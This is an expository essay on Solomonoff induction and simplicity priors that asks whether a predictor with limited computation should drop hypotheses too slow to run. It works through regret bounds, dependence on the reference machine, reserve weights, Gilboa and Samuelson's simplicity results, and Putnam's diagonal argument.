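# Should a predictor prefer hypotheses it can compute with? Limited computation and the width of a simplicity prior

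## Background: predicting with a weighted mixture of programs

A simplicity prior assigns more initial probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions. The idea belongs to the theory of induction, the study of how a reasoner should use past observations to form expectations about later ones. In its best-known mathematical form, the hypotheses are computer programs. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, based the initial probability of a sequence on the lengths of the computer inputs that produce it.

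The proposal combines two old maxims. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) traces them to Epicurus (never discard a theory that fits the observations) and William of Ockham (prefer the simplest one that does). Every program that fits the data keeps some weight, and shorter programs get more. Running time does not affect the weight, so a very short program counts the same whether it prints its next digit at once or needs longer than the age of the universe. Should a predictor with limited computing power therefore keep its weight on hypotheses it can run, and how many would that leave? The statistical side of the question is easier, and most of it follows from a single inequality.

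### One bit at a time

In the usual setting, a string of 0s and 1s arrives one bit at a time, and before each bit the predictor states a probability that it will be a 1. This setting covers many problems. Any record that fits in a computer file is already a string of bits, and Rathmanner and Hutter argue that classification (sorting items into kinds) and regression (fitting a curve) reduce to predicting how a sequence continues.

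A hypothesis here is a rule that turns the bits so far into a probability for the next one. "Every bit is a 1" is such a rule, and so is "every bit is a fair coin toss". Multiplying a rule's probabilities along a string gives the probability of the whole string under that rule; call it Pᵢ(x) for hypothesis i and string x. The prior gives hypothesis i a weight w(i), the weights add up to at most 1, and the Bayesian mixture is the weighted sum

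P(x) = w(1)P₁(x) + w(2)P₂(x) + …

The mixture's probability that bit b follows x is P(xb)/P(x). *Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) also gives a form closer to practice, in which the prediction is the average of the individual hypotheses' predictions under their current weights. After each bit, the predictor multiplies every weight by the probability that its hypothesis gave that bit, then rescales the weights so that they sum to 1.

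This example uses three hypotheses. The coin hypothesis, with starting weight 1/2, gives each bit probability 1/2. The constant hypothesis, with starting weight 1/4, gives probability 1 to the sequence 1, 1, 1, 1 and so on. The alternating hypothesis, also with starting weight 1/4, gives probability 1 to the sequence 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The observed bits are 1, 0, 1, 0. The middle columns show the weights just before each bit arrives.

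| Bit that arrives | Coin | Constant | Alternating | Mixture's probability for that bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 5/6 |
| 0 | 1/5 | 0 | 4/5 | 9/10 |

For the first bit, the sum is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 1 + 1/4 × 1 = 3/4. The second bit, a 0, reduces the constant hypothesis's weight to zero. Each later update multiplies that weight, so no run of 1s can restore it. After the fourth bit, the alternating hypothesis holds 8/9 of the weight, and the mixture gives probability 17/18 to the next bit being 1.

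### What a small weight costs

The standard score for such predictions is the log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability the predictor gave to the bit that occurred. A probability of 1 gives a loss of zero, 1/2 gives one bit, 1/1024 gives ten bits, and 0 gives an infinite loss. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the total loss on a string x is −log₂ of the probability the predictor gave to the whole string. The regret of one predictor relative to another is the difference between their total losses on the same data.

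Now compare the mixture with one of its own members. A sum of non-negative terms is at least as large as any one of them, so

P(x) ≥ w(i)Pᵢ(x).

Taking −log₂ of both sides gives

loss of the mixture ≤ loss of hypothesis i + (−log₂ w(i)).

This proves that the mixture's regret relative to hypothesis i is at most −log₂ w(i) bits for every string, regardless of length.

In the example, the mixture's four losses are 0.42, 1, 0.26 and 0.15 bits, for a total of 1.83. The alternating hypothesis has zero loss, so the mixture's regret relative to it is also 1.83 bits, below the bound of −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits. If the alternation continued, the regret would approach 2 bits but never reach it. The coin hypothesis has a loss of four bits, over two bits more than the mixture's.

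A weight of 2^−20, roughly one in a million, therefore adds at most 20 bits of loss over the whole sequence. For a sequence of a million bits, that is at most 0.00002 bits per prediction on average. The bound is uninformative for a sequence of only twenty bits, since a predictor that always assigns probability one half to each bit would lose exactly twenty bits anyway.

The derivation doesn't depend on where the sequence comes from, and Sterkenburg uses this to separate two readings. On the first, the hypotheses are candidates for how the world works. If one of them is right, a further theorem shows that the mixture's predictions approach the true probabilities with probability 1. On the second, the hypotheses are rival methods of prediction, and the mixture does nearly as well as the best of them on any sequence, even one that none of them generated. The second reading assumes less, since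 it requires only the rival methods to be computable, not nature itself. This difference grows when computation is scarce, because a natural process may take far more computation to simulate than any method a predictor could use instead.

The bound also shows how much prediction can suffer when weight is spread over more hypotheses. The weights sum to 1, so giving one hypothesis more weight leaves less for the others. If N hypotheses share the weight equally, the bound on the mixture's extra loss relative to any one of them is log₂ N bits. Going from a thousand hypotheses to a million raises this bound from about 10 bits to about 20, which is a small increase for anyone with much data. But the straightforward way to compute the mixture is to run every hypothesis in it, and that takes a thousand times as much work.

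### Programs as hypotheses

Solomonoff's mixture includes every hypothesis that a program can express, so defining it requires a reference computer. The usual choice is a universal monotone Turing machine. A Turing machine is a simple idealised computer with unlimited memory. A monotone one reads its input from left to right without going back and writes its output from left to right without erasing. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) defines such a machine as universal if, for every monotone machine T, there is a code word after which the universal machine treats the rest of the input exactly as T would. The universal machine works like the interpreter of a programming language, which reads the text of a program and then the program's data.

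The input has no spaces or end marks, so if 01 and 0110 were both code words, a machine that had just read 01 could not determine whether the word was over. A prefix-free code avoids this problem because no code word is the beginning of another. In *A Technical Introduction to Solomonoff Induction without K-Complexity*, Lang describes one way to build such a code. Each code word consists of a run of 1s, a 0, the description's length in binary, and the description itself. The run has as many 1s as the length has digits. The machine counts the 1s to find how many digits to read, then reads those digits to find how long the description is. For a description of 1,000 bits, whose length takes ten binary digits, the overhead is 21 bits.

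In a prefix-free code, the sum of 2^−ℓ over all code words, where ℓ is the length of each word, is at most 1. This is the Kraft inequality. An endless series of fair coin flips begins with a given word of length ℓ with probability 2^−ℓ. No code word is the beginning of another, so no series can begin with two different code words. These events are therefore mutually exclusive, and their probabilities add up to at most 1. The code words 0, 10 and 11 have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which are the weights in the worked example. If every string were a code word, the sum would be infinite, because the 2^ℓ strings of each length ℓ would together contribute 1.

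So 2^−ℓ is a legitimate prior weight, and −log₂ w(i) is the length of the code word in bits. The inequality also implies that at most 2^20 hypotheses, about a million, can have a weight of 2^−20 or more.

### The Solomonoff prior

Now feed the universal machine fair coin flips instead of a chosen program. The Solomonoff prior, M, gives to a string x the probability that the machine's output begins with x, as Hutter (2005), in *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence*, defines it. Some series of flips happen to start with a working program, and the chance of hitting on a particular program p is 2^−ℓ(p). Therefore

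M(x) = the sum of 2^−ℓ(p) over all minimal programs p for x,

where p is minimal if the machine has read exactly p, and no more, when it writes the last bit of x.

Troiani and Murfet point out that this sum includes both programs that compute x outright and programs that describe a probability rule and then use the remaining flips to draw x from it. Because of these samplers, M covers noisy hypotheses, such as a biased coin, as well as exact patterns.

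If we group the programs by the machine whose code word they begin with, M becomes a mixture of the kind already described. Lang defines the weight of a hypothesis as the probability that random bits begin with any of its descriptions, so a hypothesis with many long descriptions can outweigh one with a single shorter description. The more common definition counts only the shortest description. The two definitions give different priors over hypotheses, but the resulting probabilities for sequences agree up to a constant factor. *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (Wood, Sunehag and Hutter, 2011) shows that the coin-flip and mixture definitions describe the same class of priors.

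Some programs print a few bits and then nothing more, so M(x0) + M(x1) can be less than M(x). Mathematicians call a function with this kind of shortfall a semimeasure. The shortfall makes little difference to the bounds below.

M is best known for its dominance. One distribution dominates another if it is never smaller by more than a fixed constant factor, and M dominates every computable probability rule. If T is a machine that samples from such a rule, and its code word has ℓ bits, then M(x) is at least 2^−ℓ times the probability that the rule gives to x. This implies the regret bound, which *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (Young, 2026) states for arbitrary machines: M's excess log loss is less than the length in bits of the program that makes the universal machine imitate the rival. A rival with a program of 1,000 bits (125 characters of ordinary text) can therefore gain at most 1,000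 bits on M, however long the sequence. Over a million bits, that averages at most a thousandth of a bit per prediction.

Troiani and Murfet bound M's loss for a broad class of statistical models with real-valued parameters, where the bound above seems hard to apply because an exact parameter value may have infinitely many digits. They construct one program that draws the parameters at random and refines them as the sequence gets longer, and use it to show that M's loss exceeds that of the best parameter value by at most a constant plus a term that grows with the logarithm of the number of observations. In well-behaved models, the coefficient of the logarithm is half the number of parameters. For a coin with one unknown bias and a million tosses, the logarithmic term is about ten bits, on top of the constant for describing the model.

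M has one large defect, which is that it is incomputable. No program can take a string x and return M(x) to any requested accuracy. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, place M one step beyond the computable, because it can still be approximated from below. To do this, one runs all programs in parallel for longer and longer, and each time a program of length ℓ prints something that begins with x, one adds 2^−ℓ to a running total. The total approaches M(x), but one cannot tell how close it is, because a program that has not yet printed a string beginning with x may still do so. Sterkenburg notes that predictions are harder to approximate than M itself, because each is a ratio of two values of M, and a later estimate of a ratio need not be better than an earlier one.

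### Dependence on the machine

There are infinitely many universal machines, and each has its own M. Any two of them can imitate each other. If a program of c bits makes machine U behave like machine V, then on any sequence, the total loss of U's version of M exceeds that of V's by at most c bits. Defenders of the theory rely on this bound, which is a meaningful guarantee when the machines are fixed and the data is long.

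But the theory doesn't require c to be small. Suppose we rebuild an ordinary universal machine so that every ordinary program needs a thousand 1s in front of it, and any input with a 0 among its first thousand bits produces one favoured hypothesis. The machine is still universal, but the favoured hypothesis now has nearly all the weight, and every other hypothesis needs a program a thousand bits longer than before. More generally, Young notes that a bad enough choice of machine makes the error bounds arbitrarily large.

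Sterkenburg distinguishes two questions that people tend to confuse when they use the phrase "up to a constant". For two fixed machines, the lengths of a sequence's shortest descriptions, divided by the length of the sequence, converge to each other as the sequence grows. But if the machines are chosen after the sequence is fixed, the ratio between the probabilities they assign to it can be anything. Even with both machines fixed, the two predictors never come to agree on some sequences.

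The usual reply to the objection that the choice of machine is arbitrary is that different Solomonoff priors converge, with probability 1, if the data come from a computable source. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, points out that this reply conflicts with using a computable approximation, the standard response to incomputability, because approximations to different Solomonoff priors need not converge on the same predictions. For a predictor with a computing budget, the choice of machine is therefore a substantive assumption about which hypotheses are simple, and more data need not remove its effect.

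### Three meanings of width

A prior can be wide or narrow in several senses, and arguments about limited computation go wrong when they slide from one to another.

The support of a prior is the set of hypotheses with weight above zero. Epicurus's maxim applies to this set. The support of M contains every computable probability rule. Leaving a hypothesis out gives it weight zero permanently, as the first wrong bit does to the constant hypothesis, but without any observation having contradicted it.

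Fall-off is how fast the weights shrink as hypotheses get longer or slower, and it is the part of the prior that expresses Ockham's razor. Two priors can have the same support but very different fall-off. With weights of 2^−ℓ, the regret relative to a 20-bit hypothesis is at most 20 bits; with weights of 4^−ℓ, the bound is 40. Sterkenburg doubts that the preference for short programs matters in Solomonoff's theory. The guarantee comes from dominance, and feeding the machines something other than fair coin flips can generate the same class of priors, which breaks the link between weight and length. This seems right about whether a finite bound exists. But fall-off still affects the size of the bound, and the difference between 40 bits and 4,000 matters a lot with a modest amount of data.

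Effective width is the range of hypotheses that a predictor can evaluate within its computing budget, and which can therefore change its predictions. It depends on the predictor as much as on the prior. Suppose that the alternating hypothesis in the worked example took too long to run. The prior would still give it a weight of 1/4, but the predictor could use only the other two hypotheses, with weights rescaled to 2/3 and 1/3. It would give the string 1, 0, 1, 0 a probability of 2/3 × 1/16 = 1/24, a loss of 4.58 bits instead of 1.83, and it would lose another bit each time the alternation continued. The two-bit bound would no longer hold, because it requires the predictor to include the alternating hypothesis in the sum.

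The main question from here on is how effective width constrains the other two. One option is to cut the support to match it. The post *Efficient Induction* considers the simplest version, which keeps every sufficiently efficient hypothesis and discards the rest. A second option, taken by Schmidhuber (2002), is to keep the full support and make the weights decrease as running time increases. A third is to leave the prior unchanged and accept that a large part of it will go unused.

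## The argument for dropping hypotheses that cannot be used

The argument for cutting a prior's support down to the hypotheses that a predictor can run takes up only a couple of sentences in *Efficient Induction*. With its steps written out, it goes like this:

1. A predictor can issue only predictions that it can compute.
2. Nobody can compute the predictions of an uncomputable hypothesis.
3. An uncomputable hypothesis therefore never affects the predictor's output, so the predictor may as well give it zero weight.
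4. A computable hypothesis that takes longer to run than the predictor can wait never affects the output either.
5. So the predictor may as well give that hypothesis zero weight too.

Most of the argument's force comes from consistency. Solomonoff's theory already includes only hypotheses that a program can express. Anyone who defends that restriction on the grounds that nobody could use the other hypotheses seems bound to exclude a program that needs a billion years per prediction as well.

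Step 3 needs a slight qualification, because a predictor can often use something close to an uncomputable hypothesis. Suppose a coin's chance of heads is a number near 1/2 whose digits no program can print. No predictor can use that exact number, but a rule that is off by 0.001 is computable, and its expected extra loss over a million tosses is only about 3 bits. Slow hypotheses can also have close substitutes. Commenters on the post discuss the three-body problem, which is to predict how three masses move under each other's gravity. There is no simple general formula for the motion, but a computer can approximate it by moving the masses forward in small time steps. Dropping a hypothesis that has a good substitute does little harm to predictions, so the argument matters most for slow hypotheses that have none.

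### Limits on the world and limits on methods

*Efficient Induction* opens with a different reason for restricting the support, namely that the world itself seems to be computable. It then turns to a stronger claim, the extended Church–Turing thesis, according to which the universe is computable in polynomial time (a number of steps bounded by a fixed power of the size of the problem). If that thesis is right, even a predictor with unlimited time has reason to ignore slow hypotheses, since none of them is true.

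This is an empirical bet, and people have had to revise similar bets before. The post calls the thesis almost certainly false for ordinary circuits, because of quantum physics, and replaces them with quantum circuits. A commenter gives the older example of computable functions, which early on all seemed as if they might be primitive recursive. Roughly, this means that a program can calculate them using only loops whose number of repetitions is fixed before they start. The Ackermann function turned out to be a counterexample, because it is computable but grows too fast to be primitive recursive. A prior over primitive recursive rules alone would have permanently excluded it.

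Sterkenburg (2016), in *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor*, doubts even the weaker claim that nature is computable. The concept of computability was meant to capture what people can calculate, and he sees little ground, even after decades of debate, for treating it as a constraint on the world. Sterkenburg quotes the statistician Schervish, who made the same point in a 1985 comment on Dawid's *Calibration-Based Empirical Probability* (1985). Dawid had shown that any two sequences of forecasts that meet a certain criterion must agree in the long run. Schervish replied that Nature is not, to his knowledge, "hampered by the same computability restrictions as statisticians are". His remark applies at least as well to limits on computing time, because even if nature is computable, it need not be computable on a particular forecaster's machine in the time available.

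A limit on methods is much easier to defend than a limit on nature, because the prediction methods that people can design are plausibly all algorithms, whatever nature does. A mixture can be read as a collection of possible sources or of prediction methods, and Sterkenburg names success on each reading. A predictor is reliable if its predictions converge to the true probabilities, which requires the true source to be in the mixture's support. It is optimal if it does about as well as any computable predictor, which requires only that the mixture include the rival methods.

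Suppose the predictor deletes a slow hypothesis H, as in step 5. If H generates the data, the predictor loses its guarantee of reliability, and its predictions may never approach the true probabilities. It remains optimal among predictors with the same computing budget, because none of them can run H either. Any fast method that did nearly as well as H would still be in the support. So the usability argument works as an argument about optimality, but it gives no reason to expect good predictions.

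Steps 4 and 5 overlook a difference between speed and computability. The limits of Turing machines apply to everyone, so no human rival can ever gain an advantage from an uncomputable rule. But time budgets vary. A predictor that drops every hypothesis needing more than an hour may face a rival with a thousand times the computing power, and its regret relative to that rival can grow without limit. For slow hypotheses, then, the argument can show at most that the predictor will match every method that computes no more than it does. This is a weaker kind of optimality, though it is hard to see what more one could fairly ask. A predictor may not be able to achieve even this, since running many methods takes more computation than running one.

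Sterkenburg compares the appeal to optimality with Hans Reichenbach's vindication of induction from the 1930s. Reichenbach accepted that nobody can prove in advance that induction will succeed, because the world might produce a sequence on which it fails. He tried to show that induction succeeds wherever success is attainable. His method, the straight rule, estimates the long-run frequency as the frequency observed so far, and it succeeds whenever the observed frequencies converge to a limit. Sterkenburg finds Reichenbach's attempt ultimately unconvincing, but he considers the version with computable predictors more promising because a bound on regret supports it.

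The bound is weaker than Reichenbach's idea might suggest. As Sterkenburg points out, the mixture may fail to converge to the right answers on a sequence even when some predictor in the pool does. The bound only limits the mixture's total loss. With a time budget, the Reichenbachian argument would be that a predictor with an hour per prediction loses nothing by assuming that an hour is enough, because if it isn't, nobody with an hour could have done well. This can justify the assumption as a policy for someone who has to predict anyway, but it doesn't make it any more likely that an hour is enough.

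### Belief and use

The obvious objection is that a prior weight is a degree of belief, and how strongly a predictor believes a hypothesis should depend on how likely it is to be true, not on how easy it is to compute with. Suppose a predictor gives a hypothesis zero weight because it is too slow to compute, then gets a faster computer and gives it a positive weight. If the weight expresses belief, the hypothesis has become more credible without any new evidence.

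The natural reply is that one can use a theory without believing it more than its rivals. Engineers calculate the load on a bridge with Newton's mechanics while believing that relativity is closer to the truth. Similarly, a predictor can leave a slow hypothesis out of its calculations and still think it quite likely to be true. This reply seems right, but accepting it means giving up part of the original conclusion. Steps 3 and 5 would then show only which hypotheses the predictor should leave out of the program it runs, not which ones it should give zero weight.

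Separating belief from use also shrinks the set of hypotheses that the argument applies to. The same hypothesis can have many programs, and the short ones are not always fast. For example, the schoolbook method for multiplying two matrices has a short program, while the fastest known methods for very large matrices need longer ones. If a predictor knows that a short, slow program and a long, fast one always give the same answers, it can use the short program to set the hypothesis's weight and the fast one to compute the predictions. Step 5 then applies only to hypotheses for which the predictor knows no fast program.

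Even then, a predictor may be able to use a hypothesis that it cannot run. Suppose that a slow program ends by printing each bit of its result twice. The predictor may be unable to compute the result in time, but it can see from the program that the second bit of each pair must repeat the first. The hypothesis then settles half of the predictions with almost no computation. Physical theories are often like this, since one may know that a simulation conserves energy without being able to run it. So step 4 is false as stated, and needs the further condition that the predictor cannot derive anything from the hypothesis with less computation than running it would take.

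### Deletion and reserve weight

If the predictor sets a hypothesis aside, it can delete it or keep a record of its weight. Deleting it is the stronger claim, because it gives the hypothesis zero weight. In the Bayesian framework, as Sterkenburg explains in the 2016 paper, the hypotheses with positive weight represent the patterns that the predictor is prepared to extend into the future. The predictor excludes patterns with zero weight from the outset. Deletion is therefore a claim about what the data could be like, and a shortage of computing time is no evidence for that claim.

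The alternative is for the predictor to give the hypothesis its usual weight, mark it as not yet evaluated, and not redistribute that weight among the others. The definition of a mixture allows this, since the weights may sum to less than 1.

Suppose again that the alternating hypothesis from the earlier example, which has a weight of 1/4, is too slow to run. The coin hypothesis, which started at 1/2, has twice the weight of the constant one whether the predictor deletes the alternating hypothesis or holds its 1/4 in reserve. A predictor that averages over the hypotheses it can run will therefore make the same predictions either way.

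The difference appears when a faster computer arrives, say after twenty bits of strict alternation. The predictor with a reserve can now run the alternating hypothesis on the recorded data and find that it gave those twenty bits a probability of 1. The coin hypothesis gave them 2^−20, and the data rule out the constant hypothesis. The odds favoring the alternating hypothesis over the coin hypothesis are therefore 1/4 to (1/2 × 2^−20), or about 524,000 to 1, and the next prediction is nearly certain. The predictor does not recover its losses from the first twenty bits, but it loses almost nothing more.

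If a predictor deletes a hypothesis, its weight becomes zero, and Bayesian updating cannot raise it because updating only multiplies weights. The predictor could put the hypothesis back by hand, but it would have to choose a weight after seeing the data, and Bayesian updating has no rule for that. It could instead keep the unused hypothesis in reserve with its prior weight, which is easy to set under a simplicity prior because a program's length fixes its weight before anyone runs it. The predictor would then have to store the whole record of past bits to work out later how well the hypothesis would have done. It can also reserve weight only for hypotheses it can write down, so the reserve does nothing by itself for ideas that nobody has had.

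On this view, the full prior is an ideal, and the predictor approximates it as well as its computing power allows. Sterkenburg likens this to what the philosopher Carr calls ideal epistemology, the search for norms of rationality that bounded reasoners can approximate but never satisfy. The usual approximation to Solomonoff's predictor limits the number of computing steps, and raising that limit brings it closer to the original.

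He doubts that this gives a bounded reasoner much guidance. For any computable prediction method, one can choose a universal machine and a step limit that make the method count as an approximation to Solomonoff's. And every computable approximation lacks the universal reliability that made the ideal attractive. In his view, little remains beyond the advice to include as many hypotheses as possible. This criticism considerably weakens the idea that a predictor can use the ideal to choose which hypotheses to run today, but it does less damage to the reserve, which fixes in advance what happens to the other hypotheses if the budget grows.

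### Why shorter hypotheses should get more weight

The usability argument tests each hypothesis separately, and the test has only two outcomes. A 20-bit program and a 20,000-bit program that both run within the budget pass equally. The argument can therefore say which hypotheses belong in the support, but it is silent on fall-off. *Efficient Induction* concedes this. It offers no comparable justification for penalising complexity, only the observation that doing so has worked well so far for screening out physical theories. (It also rejects the plain cut-off on efficiency, because a hypothesis's running time depends on how large a universe it describes.)

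Solomonoff's convergence theorem does not supply the missing justification for preferring simplicity. In the 2016 paper, Sterkenburg reconstructs the usual argument from the theorem. On this argument, Solomonoff's predictors favour sequences with short descriptions and are reliable in essentially every case, so a preference for simplicity leads to the truth. He then restates both premises using the equivalence between the coin-flip and mixture definitions of the prior. Favouring short descriptions means giving positive weight to every effective hypothesis, where "effective" means that a program can at least approximate its probabilities from below. "Essentially every case" means every case in which an effective hypothesis generates the data. The argument therefore shows only that predictors which assume an effective source are reliable if the source is effective. The theorem also holds for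 any countable set of hypotheses, with any positive weights on them, so a mixture over fast hypotheses is reliable if the source is fast, whether or not the shorter ones get more weight.

Arithmetic gives a different reason for weights to fall as programs get longer. Because the weights sum to at most 1, only finitely many hypotheses can reach any given positive weight, and every program longer than the longest of these must have a smaller weight. If the support contains programs of every length, the weights must eventually shrink, even without assuming Ockham's razor.

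But the weights only have to shrink eventually, so a prior could give every billion-bit program more weight than any shorter one and start declining only after that. The same reasoning applies to any measure for which only finitely many programs fall at or below a given value. Running time is one such measure, since a program that finishes within a given number of steps can't have read more bits than that. So the weights must also shrink eventually as running time grows.

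A strict computing limit removes even this weak constraint. If the whole computation has to finish within T steps, at most 2^T programs can matter, and the predictor can give finitely many programs equal weight. Equal weights would be a poor choice, though. With roughly 2^T different hypotheses, the bound on regret would be about T bits. No program can print more than T bits in T steps, and a predictor that answers 1/2 every time loses only one bit on each, so the bound would guarantee nothing. With weights of 2^−ℓ, the bound for a short hypothesis stays small however large the budget. A bounded predictor therefore still has good reason to want weights that fall off with length, even though the mathematics no longer requires them.

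### A preference for simplicity without computing limits

In *Preferring Simplicity*, the economists Gilboa and Samuelson (2009) defend fall-off without appealing to scarce computation. In one of their examples, two commuters record whether a bus runs in successive twelve-hour periods and get 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. Sally concludes that the bus runs in every second period. Lisa has no preference among theories that fit, and she happens to pick the binary digits of 43/128, which match all six observations but continue 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. She could equally have picked 42/128, which predicts that the bus never runs again. Lisa has no trouble computing, but too many theories fit the record and she has no way to choose between them.

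In Gilboa and Samuelson's basic model, an agent predicts a 0 or a 1 in each period and scores a point if it is right. A deterministic process from a countable list generates the observations, and every finite record fits at least one process on the list. An agent that looks only at fit will always find some fitting theories that predict 0 next and others that predict 1. Gilboa and Samuelson assume that it chooses evenly between the two predictions, so its long-run success rate is one half. An agent that always uses the simplest theory that fits has a long-run rate of 1.

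Their definition of a simplicity order allows only finitely many theories to be at least as simple as any given one. Every wrong prediction eliminates the theory the agent was using. If 999 other theories are at least as simple as the true one, the agent can make at most 999 mistakes.

This proof does not depend on what "simple" means. Gilboa and Samuelson note that any ranking of this kind would do, whether it comes from program length, taste or social convention. They add that a Bayesian prior over countably many theories defines such a ranking, and that one can build a prior from a ranking. Gilboa and Samuelson (2011) similarly find, in *Subjectivity in Inductive Inference*, that agents who use no subjective considerations learn ineffectively, again with unlimited reasoning power. "Subjectivity" arguably describes the result better than "simplicity" does. The choice of ranking still affects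 the number of mistakes, since the agent makes far fewer when the true theory is ranked tenth than when it is ranked billionth.

In one case of the model, the agent can do without a ranking of theories. The agent keeps its theory until the data refute it and then picks a replacement. In one example, every observation is a 0, but each replacement predicts a 1 at some later point, so the agent never tries the true theory and is right only half the time. Gilboa and Samuelson show that the agent's success rate rises to 1 if it draws each replacement from a fixed distribution that gives every theory a positive probability, restricted to the theories that still fit the data. Long-run success in the deterministic game therefore doesn't need a preference for simple theories, as long as the agent eventually tries the true one and then keeps it.

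Noise makes a stronger case for simplicity. Suppose that each observation differs from the true theory's prediction with probability ε, where ε is below one half. The true theory will eventually make mistakes, while some contrived theory will always fit the past perfectly, so an agent that insists on the best fit will abandon the true theory. Tolerating some misfit doesn't help by itself, because too many theories still qualify, and the success rate stays at one half. Adding a preference for simple theories may not be enough either. Gilboa and Samuelson construct a group of simple theories that each predict well except when the agent is relying on them, and the agent is right only a fraction ε of the time, which is worse than guessing. They solve this by also requiring a theory to have fitted well over a long stretch of the past. With a suitable tolerance, the success rate can then come arbitrarily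 close to 1 − ε, the best that anyone could achieve. This requirement can't replace the preference for simplicity, because a theory contrived after the fact also fits every earlier part of the record.

The agents in these results have unlimited memory and computing power, so they don't prefer simple theories because of limits on either. Gilboa and Samuelson suggest that such limits may even help. A reasoner who can't think of every theory that fits may end up with the simple ones, and so do better than one who can think of them all but has no preference among them.

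They also consider what happens when the true process is missing from the agent's list, which is the danger in deleting hypotheses. They use computability to justify a countable list of theories, but note that the true process need not share the agent's limits. The agent can protect itself by guessing at random whenever its average score falls slightly below one half. In the long run it then never does worse than the agent that looks only at fit, and it does better whenever the true process is on its list. A predictor that has deleted slow hypotheses could use the same safeguard to stop relying on theories that keep failing, though this would not recover the lost accuracy.

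Running time enters the model only when the agent has to be a program. The agent then can't restrict its list to programs that always produce an answer, because no program can identify them all. For every computable way of choosing theories, there is a computable process against which it does no better than chance. Gilboa and Samuelson get a positive result by considering only processes that produce each observation within a fixed number of steps, however long the history. This limit may differ between processes. A single computable method then reaches a success rate of 1 against all of these processes by ranking theories on a combination of program length and computing time.

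## Why a predictor cannot cover every hypothesis as costly as itself

Gilboa and Samuelson's last result, that every computable way of choosing theories does no better than chance against some computable process, resembles an argument that the philosopher Hilary Putnam published in 1963. Putnam was criticising Rudolf Carnap, who wanted formal rules for how strongly a body of evidence supports a prediction. He named two conditions that such a rule should meet. Sterkenburg restates them for predictors:

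1. The predictor's probabilities converge to the right answers on every sequence that a program can print.
2. The predictor is itself computable.

No predictor meets both. Given any computable predictor p, we can build a sequence one bit at a time. At each step, we run p on the bits so far and make the next bit whichever value p gives the lower probability, or 0 if the two are tied. p never gives the actual next bit a probability above 1/2, so it never converges on this sequence. Yet the sequence is computable, because a program that contains a copy of p can print it. Mathematicians call this kind of construction diagonalisation.

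The predictor p loses at least one bit on every observation. A hypothesis that generates the sequence loses nothing, so p's regret relative to it is at least n bits after n observations. A predictor that always assigned probability 1/2 to each outcome would lose no more than p.

### The construction on a simple predictor

Laplace's rule of succession gives the next bit a probability of (number of 1s so far + 1)/(number of bits so far + 2) of being 1. The table shows the first six steps of Putnam's construction for this rule.

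| Bits so far | Rule's probability for a 1 | Bit chosen | Rule's probability for that bit | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1.58 |
| 0, 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2/5 | 1 | 2/5 | 1.32 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 3/7 | 1 | 3/7 | 1.22 |

The result is strict alternation, an easy pattern to spot. Laplace's rule uses only the number of 1s, not their order, so it loses 7.13 bits on six observations.

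Suppose we give half the weight to Laplace's rule and half to the hypothesis that the sequence runs 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. The new predictor loses at most one bit in total on that sequence, but the construction now produces a different one. At the start, the predictor assigns a probability of only 1/4 to a 1, so the construction begins with a 1, which eliminates the alternating hypothesis. After that the predictor is just Laplace's rule again, and the full sequence begins 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1. If we added this sequence as a hypothesis too, the construction would produce yet another.

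The argument gives one bad sequence for each computable predictor but doesn't show how common such sequences are. There is no reason to expect ordinary data to track a particular program's mistakes, although an opponent who knows the program might choose data that do. The argument does show that no computable predictor can match M's guarantee of losing only a bounded amount relative to every computable rule.

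### Bringing in new hypotheses

Putnam thought scientists could do better than Carnap's rules. In his hypothetico-deductive method, people propose hypotheses over time, and the predictor uses the earliest proposal that has fitted all the data so far. If anyone proposes the true computable hypothesis, the method eventually settles on it.

Building on work by Kelly and colleagues, Sterkenburg argues in *Universal Prediction* (2018) that this comparison is unfair to Carnap. Putnam's method gets its hypotheses from outside. If a program supplies them, the program and the method together form one computable predictor, and Putnam's construction applies to it. If the supply includes every computable hypothesis, no program can generate it. A Bayesian mixture with the same outside help would do just as well. Sterkenburg concludes that Putnam leaves us with two dubious options: either science cannot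 discover some computable patterns, or science is itself incomputable.

A predictor that keeps slow hypotheses in reserve and evaluates them on a schedule set by a program is still a single computable predictor. The reserve can greatly improve its predictions, but there will always be a computable sequence on which the predictor fails.

Randomising the predictor doesn't help either. *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) points out that a program can simulate a randomised predictor, estimate how likely it is to give each answer, and output the bit the predictor is less likely to predict. The predictor's success rate is then not significantly better than guessing.

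### The same argument with a time limit

For a predictor p, Putnam's construction gives the hypothesis "the next bit is the one that p considers less likely". Applying this hypothesis to a given history requires only running p once and comparing two numbers, so each prediction takes almost exactly as much computation as one of p's own. Yet p's regret relative to it can grow by a bit or more with every observation. So a predictor cannot cover all the hypotheses that need about as much computation as it does, even if it ignores everything slower.

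Printing the sequence from the beginning takes longer than making a single prediction, since it requires one run of p for each bit. Suppose p needs n² steps on a history of n bits. A prediction after 1,000 bits then takes a million steps, while printing the first 1,000 bits takes about 333 million. In general, if p needs at most nᵏ steps, printing the first n bits takes at most about nᵏ⁺¹. This is still polynomial time, so every polynomial-time predictor fails on some polynomial-time sequence.

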